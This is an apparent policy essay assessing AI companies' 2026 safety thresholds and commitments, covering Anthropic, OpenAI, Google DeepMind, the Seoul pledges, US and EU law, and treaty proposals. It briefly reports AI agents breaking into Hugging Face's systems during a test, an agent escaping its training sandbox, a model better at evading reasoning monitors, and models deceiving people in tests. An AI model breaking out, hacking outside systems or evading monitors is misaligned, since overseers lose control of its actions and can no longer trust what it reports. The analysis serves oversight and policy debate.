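- report on all of this, with a review by at least one outside expert

The recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic has not promised to follow alone, are much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not make anyone much more likely to cause a catastrophe, even teams backed by the most powerful states. The argument should also cover its own staff, including the chief executive. The developer should also show that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. By then AI might be doing much of the safety research, so the developer should consider whether its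 models have manipulated the evidence.

None of Anthropic's own plans requires it to stop training or releasing models. Its remaining promises to delay depend on competitors. The one that best fits a declaration based on expectations applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic almost certainly did not meet this condition.

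It is less clear whether Anthropic must now get an outside review. That requirement depends on whether a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold, and Anthropic has declared that the company met the threshold without naming a model that did. Anthropic could therefore decide the requirement does not apply yet, even though METR has already reviewed the sections on automated research in both of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

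### The delayed training run

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of development, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. He also described steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

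The most widely reported step was Anthropic's postponement of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Its other research continued, though headlines such as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) could give the impression that it had stopped work on a model. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong forum post, the company had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend.

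Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He did not mention the research threshold in that passage. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that he stressed the decision was proactive and did not follow a security incident. OpenAI, by contrast, had delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet.

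The threshold may still have contributed to the delay. Security and alignment are two of the main subjects on which the policy recommends strong arguments at this stage, and Anthropic declared the threshold met the same month training was due to start. But the policy did not require the delay, and Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September. It seems most likely that the same signs of acceleration led to both the declaration and the delay, so the delay shouldn't count as a company carrying out an if-then commitment.

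Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The wait is meant to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

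This new if-then commitment is in one way better than the research threshold, because Anthropic trains a leading model fairly often and should have several chances to keep or break the commitment within a year or two. However, Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier, and it calls the waiting period an experiment. Outsiders would also need the embedded evaluators to confirm that nobody used a model early.

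Amodei makes another conditional promise in the essay. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes people can build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not describe what evidence would change his mind, so nobody could show that Anthropic had met this condition and carried on anyway.

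### Was the slowdown large enough?

The day after the essay, the AI Futures Project said it was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's estimates of how much time each measure would gain. Delaying pretraining by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

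These figures are rough, because they come from the same forecasting model that failed to predict the recent acceleration. They also don't measure what Amodei meant when he called six weeks "very substantial", which was that six weeks is a long time in a race where the leaders are only months apart. A company that delays can lose much of its lead without slowing dangerous capabilities much. Giving up that lead is evidence that the company is sincere, but how much safer anyone is depends on how far the delay slows those capabilities.

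The AI Futures Project had larger disagreements with Amodei. It wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would allow without a deal. It also prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research to a rule that blocks models at certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved enough. A cap would apply without anyone first having to agree that a model was dangerous. This preference is reasonable, given how long METR and Anthropic spent discussing whether the company had crossed one threshold.

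Other readers questioned whether there had been a delay at all. Under the LessWrong post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that a false public statement would be so egregious that an employee would probably expose it. Neither offered evidence about Anthropic's original schedule. The embedded evaluators could perhaps check that schedule. They could also check the "higher standard" the model has to meet before training starts, which Amodei did not define in the passage about the delay.

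### Did people believe the warning more?

Many people who follow AI closely became more worried in November, but mostly because of a study by METR, an outside evaluator. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and the AI Futures Project cited it as the main reason for its new dates. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported the finding to a general audience the day it came out. Zinner, writing two days after Anthropic declared in a prospectus that the threshold had been met, found no announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, and a warning that appears only in a prospectus is unlikely to persuade the public.

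In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that METR's study had surprised people. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that their research was speeding up, and he thought people should already have believed them. Many didn't, which suggests that AI companies have limited credibility when they warn about their own technology. People may suspect that such claims are partly advertising, and METR had less reason to exaggerate.

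The threshold still helped indirectly. Anthropic had named a factor of two in advance, so METR and Cotra could compare their findings with a definite number. The policy also required Risk Reports, which gave METR written claims to check. Without them, a public statement that research was "significantly faster" would have been almost impossible to dispute.

The declaration should raise trust in Anthropic a little. In the earlier example, half of reliable companies would declare a trigger met over some period, compared with a fifth of unreliable ones, so a declaration should raise trust from 50% to 71%. But Anthropic was selling shares, and American law can make a company liable for leaving important facts out of a prospectus. Some investors would also see faster research as good news. If these incentives led 40% of unreliable companies to make the same declaration, trust should rise only to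 56%.

In August, Mowshowitz had predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* how AI companies would treat their thresholds. If a model technically crossed one but seemed harmless, he expected the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If a model was obviously risky but had not technically crossed one, he expected the company to act as though it had. Events so far fit the second prediction better than the first. Anthropic did not rewrite the threshold in November, and it delayed a training run when none of its rules required it to. But if companies slow down only when they are worried, their thresholds add little to their judgment, and they are again asking the public to trust them.

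## Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in law

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the highest cyberattack threshold in its safety framework. Anthropic, by contrast, had applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that a threshold had been crossed. OpenAI had also stopped some of its training that summer, so its experience is better evidence than Anthropic's of what a company does when acting on a trigger is expensive.

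### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises not to release one until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the "Critical" threshold could open up new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

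In its 2025 revision, OpenAI moved persuasion, one of the original triggers, out of the framework and into its product usage rules. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written soon afterwards, argued that the new version "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model. OpenAI had to work out its response 16 months later, with the model already in training.

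| Date | What OpenAI declared | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | It would treat ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical weapons | Release with the matching safeguards |
| February 2026 | It would treat a model as High for cybersecurity for the first time | Release, with stronger safeguards at each later launch |
| 7 August 2026 | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity | A pause in any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
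| 1 September 2026 | Astra was Critical for cybersecurity | Release from 3 September, with the strongest cyber abilities limited to a few testers |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra was High for self-improvement | Release with more monitoring |

The first declaration, in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, was a precaution like Anthropic's. The Astra declaration rested on stronger evidence. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of attacking known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In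 tests led by experts, it also took control of a computer after the computer's browser opened a file.

Companies can measure this threshold more directly than the one for biological weapons, because they can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated machine. Such a test is close to the "limit eval" that Karnofsky wanted to pair with each trigger. It also made it harder for OpenAI to argue that Astra had not passed.

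It is harder to tell how much of OpenAI's response was due to the threshold. That summer, agents running another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the slowdown to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. Two weeks later, the company described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in alone.

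The steps described in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) are better evidence that the trigger worked. The day after concluding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. It also began monitoring everything Astra did with tools, and this kind of monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models. OpenAI took on these burdens before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold.

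OpenAI then took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to declaring its safeguards sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems, while the earlier model did so in 56% of trials. These are large improvements, but about one jailbreak in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, leaving OpenAI's other defenses to catch it. The framework sets no passing score, and OpenAI itself judged that this was good enough.

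Later events gave some reason to doubt that judgment. In September OpenAI again stopped training and testing its strongest models because an agent had broken out of its isolated training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI acted on its threshold but not on some of its staff's warnings.

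In November, OpenAI declared that its model had reached High for self-improvement, meaning that it helps about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised OpenAI for admitting this instead of dodging the question. But the company also reported that in some tests the new model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, one of the main safeguards OpenAI had introduced for Astra. A safeguard that is adequate when a model reaches a trigger can therefore work less well on the next model, even if the company keeps it in place.

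OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite as its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, most of which date from 2023. The timing resembles the central banks' and Anthropic's, but OpenAI applied the old wording to Astra two weeks after the announcement, when it could have changed it first. OpenAI also needs a new version because Critical is the framework's highest level, and the framework doesn't specify what should happen when a model goes well beyond it.

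### Google DeepMind's recommended security levels

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. The current version, 3.1, is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. The company calls its main triggers Critical Capability Levels and sets "alert thresholds" below them, which work like Karnofsky's buffer. Version 3.1 also adds lower levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

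One of Google DeepMind's triggers is similar to Anthropic's research threshold. A model reaches it if the company has used the model to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google DeepMind recommends that anyone with such a model protect its weights at "security level 3" on a scale from RAND, which may involve ensuring that no employee can access the weights alone. A model reaches a higher trigger if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. The company recommends level 4 for such a model.

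Anthropic and METR could argue over whether 1.97 was close enough to two, but Google DeepMind doesn't define "substantially" with a number. The safeguard is also looser than it first appears, because the security levels are recommendations for the whole field. The company can continue developing a model with weaker security than recommended if it decides the protection is adequate for some other reason. It can also lower security if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

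Google DeepMind promises to investigate and draw up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. If the company finds that the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Moving it is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious, but a company could also do so to avoid acting on an inconvenient warning.

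In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It released both models, with extra precautions against misuse for Deep Think. Unlike OpenAI's declaration about Astra, these alerts warned only that a model might be close to a trigger. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with, the framework commits Google DeepMind only to "aim" to share relevant information with governments.

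*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the Substack newsletter Frontier Risk, concludes that the update is an improvement overall, particularly its lower warning levels and stricter basic security. But it calls the new governance section thin and criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability. It also notes that this was the only version Google DeepMind released without an announcement. Anthropic's revisions drew much criticism partly because the company explained them so publicly.

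### Weaker safeguards if a competitor goes first

Both frameworks make allowances for competitors that are less careful. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its framework, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, admit publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

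Google DeepMind's version has fewer conditions. When the company decides whether a release is safe enough, it can consider whether other public models have the same dangerous abilities and weaker protections, since one more such model might add little risk. When securing model weights, it can accept the level of security that others use for similar models. It does not have to announce that it has done so.

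The argument about added risk is correct for a single company's decision. If anyone can already get dangerous advice from one model, a second model that offers the same advice makes less difference than the first did. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay above its rival's standard is a partial remedy, because two companies that both kept such a promise could not keep lowering their standards indefinitely in response to each other, as companies free to match their rivals could.

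Under these clauses, progress at other companies can weaken a safeguard even when its trigger stays the same. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice trying to make a biological weapon with the help available from 2021 tools, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Other companies' progress therefore can't make a model look less dangerous on either trigger.

OpenAI has since proposed a way for companies to avoid this. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman want to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and argue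 that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind.

Perplexity is a number, so it would leave less room for argument than "substantially". However, it may measure the wrong thing, as WHO's measure of spread did for swine flu. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one had learned to attack computer systems in later training. Altman and Brockman have so far described what an if-then commitment might look like without making one. They did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty.

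### The promises made in Seoul

Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk before the AI summit in France in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. The Seoul commitments were partly dated and partly if-then, so one can compare how well companies kept each part.

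By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The 12 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The other eight had publicly missed the date but faced no consequences. METR also counted how many frameworks contained each of several features.

| Feature | Frameworks that have it, out of 12 |
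|---|---|
| Protections when releasing a model | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

All 12 companies that published a framework explained how they would revise their promises, but only eight described when they would stop developing a model. The other four left out the most demanding part of what they had agreed to in Seoul. These counts are generous, because METR recorded only whether a feature was present, not how strict it was. They also reflect Anthropic's policy before it withdrew its general promise to pause.

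The published triggers also vary widely. Most frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but Meta's has no threshold for AI research. Cohere's concentrates on harms such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores, which outsiders can check more easily, while Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible. People who hear that 12 companies have "safety frameworks" could easily think the companies have all made the same promise.

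### What the law adds

California, New York and the European Union have each set rules for these frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. Its central duty, as quoted by METR, is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from January 2027, follows California's law closely. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

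| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Give regulators a framework with measurable levels of risk and follow it |
| May a company rewrite its thresholds? | Yes, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, if it records what changed and why, and sends regulators the new version within five business days |
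| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

The main effect of the American laws is to turn a company's public promise into a duty that a state attorney general can enforce. A company would break the law if it announced a safeguard and then quietly ignored it, or if it made materially misleading statements about whether it was following its framework. Before 2026 the only penalty was a loss of reputation.

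But neither state requires any particular threshold, and a company that finds its own too demanding can replace it if it explains the change. Anthropic did this in February 2026, and no law forced it to give up the new version. The laws could even make frameworks worse. A precise promise is now easier to sue over than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to write "sufficiently minimize" and avoid numbers. A company can also keep its bolder promises out of the legal document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

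New York nearly went further. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a legal trigger that companies could not rewrite. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the fines, which would have been as high as $30 million.

A $1 million fine is small for companies of this size. Basu mentions reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, which is 30,000 times as much. The European penalty is much more serious, since 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

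The European Code also does the most to stop triggers from becoming obsolete. For each major risk, a company must define measurable levels, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. Astra has reached OpenAI's highest level for cyberattacks, so OpenAI seems to need a new one to comply. The rule prevents a company from passing its last trigger and having no commitments left, but it doesn't ensure that the next threshold is sensible.

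### The White House accord

The United States government has preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor to check them again, and have an independent board committee oversee it all.

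None of these layers depends on a model reaching a threshold, so the accord has no trigger that a company could move. It also never requires a company to stop. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The outside audit is the most useful part, because the American state laws usually leave companies to judge their own compliance. An auditor could check whether OpenAI's safeguards for Astra worked as described. But the accord creates no legal duty to hire one and leaves any legislation for later.

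### Two ways to stop triggers from drifting

People tend to revise a trigger just as a model approaches it, when they know what they would give up by keeping the promise. Advocates of "retroactive" if-then commitments try to avoid this by asking what people would have promised several years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might have agreed to pause AI development if a model seemed to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done things like this in tests. The advocates therefore argue that companies should act as though they had made the promise, and pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies have put them in place. The advocates would also count borderline cases, because they think companies should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous.

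This is a good way to notice how far standards have moved. The main objection is that nobody made these promises, so people today have to invent them, already knowing which conditions models have met. How strict a promise they imagine will depend on whether they want a pause. People in 2020 could also have been wrong. Anthropic decided in 2024 that early signs of autonomy did not justify the safeguards it had attached to them a year before, which may have been a sensible correction. Requiring safety researchers to agree before a pause ends could also make it last indefinitely, since they disagree about a great deal.

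It would be fairer to hold companies to old promises they wrote down. OpenAI's 2023 framework, Anthropic's first policy and the Seoul commitments are public, so anyone can work out what they would require of today's models. A company could still argue that an old promise was a mistake, but it couldn't deny making it.

The second proposal would take the decision away from companies. Otto (2024), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, wants states, including at least the United States and China, to agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI comes too close to escaping human control (*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)*). Governments that doubt the danger is near could sign without giving anything up yet, which is also Karnofsky's main argument for if-then commitments. The treaty would also remove the excuse for competitor clauses,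 because rivals would have to stop at the same time, and each state would have a reason to check on the others.

The treaty's trigger is still undefined. Otto would let the public AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere decide how close is too close. A commenter, harfe, replied that this was hardly a solution if the institutes still had to work out the crucial details, and Otto accepted that others would have to fill in a lot, including when to pause. Otto did suggest that companies could continue to build general AI systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below about 0.002% a year, which Otto gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. That is one accident in 50,000 years, which is too rare to confirm from a safety record, so regulators would have to rely on theoretical arguments about systems that even their developers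 do not fully understand.

The institutes also belong to governments that want to win the AI race. Since Otto wrote, the British and American institutes have both dropped "safety" from their names. States would probably find it easiest to agree on a trigger while every country's models were still far below it, but by late 2026 two leading American companies had each declared that they had met one of their own triggers.
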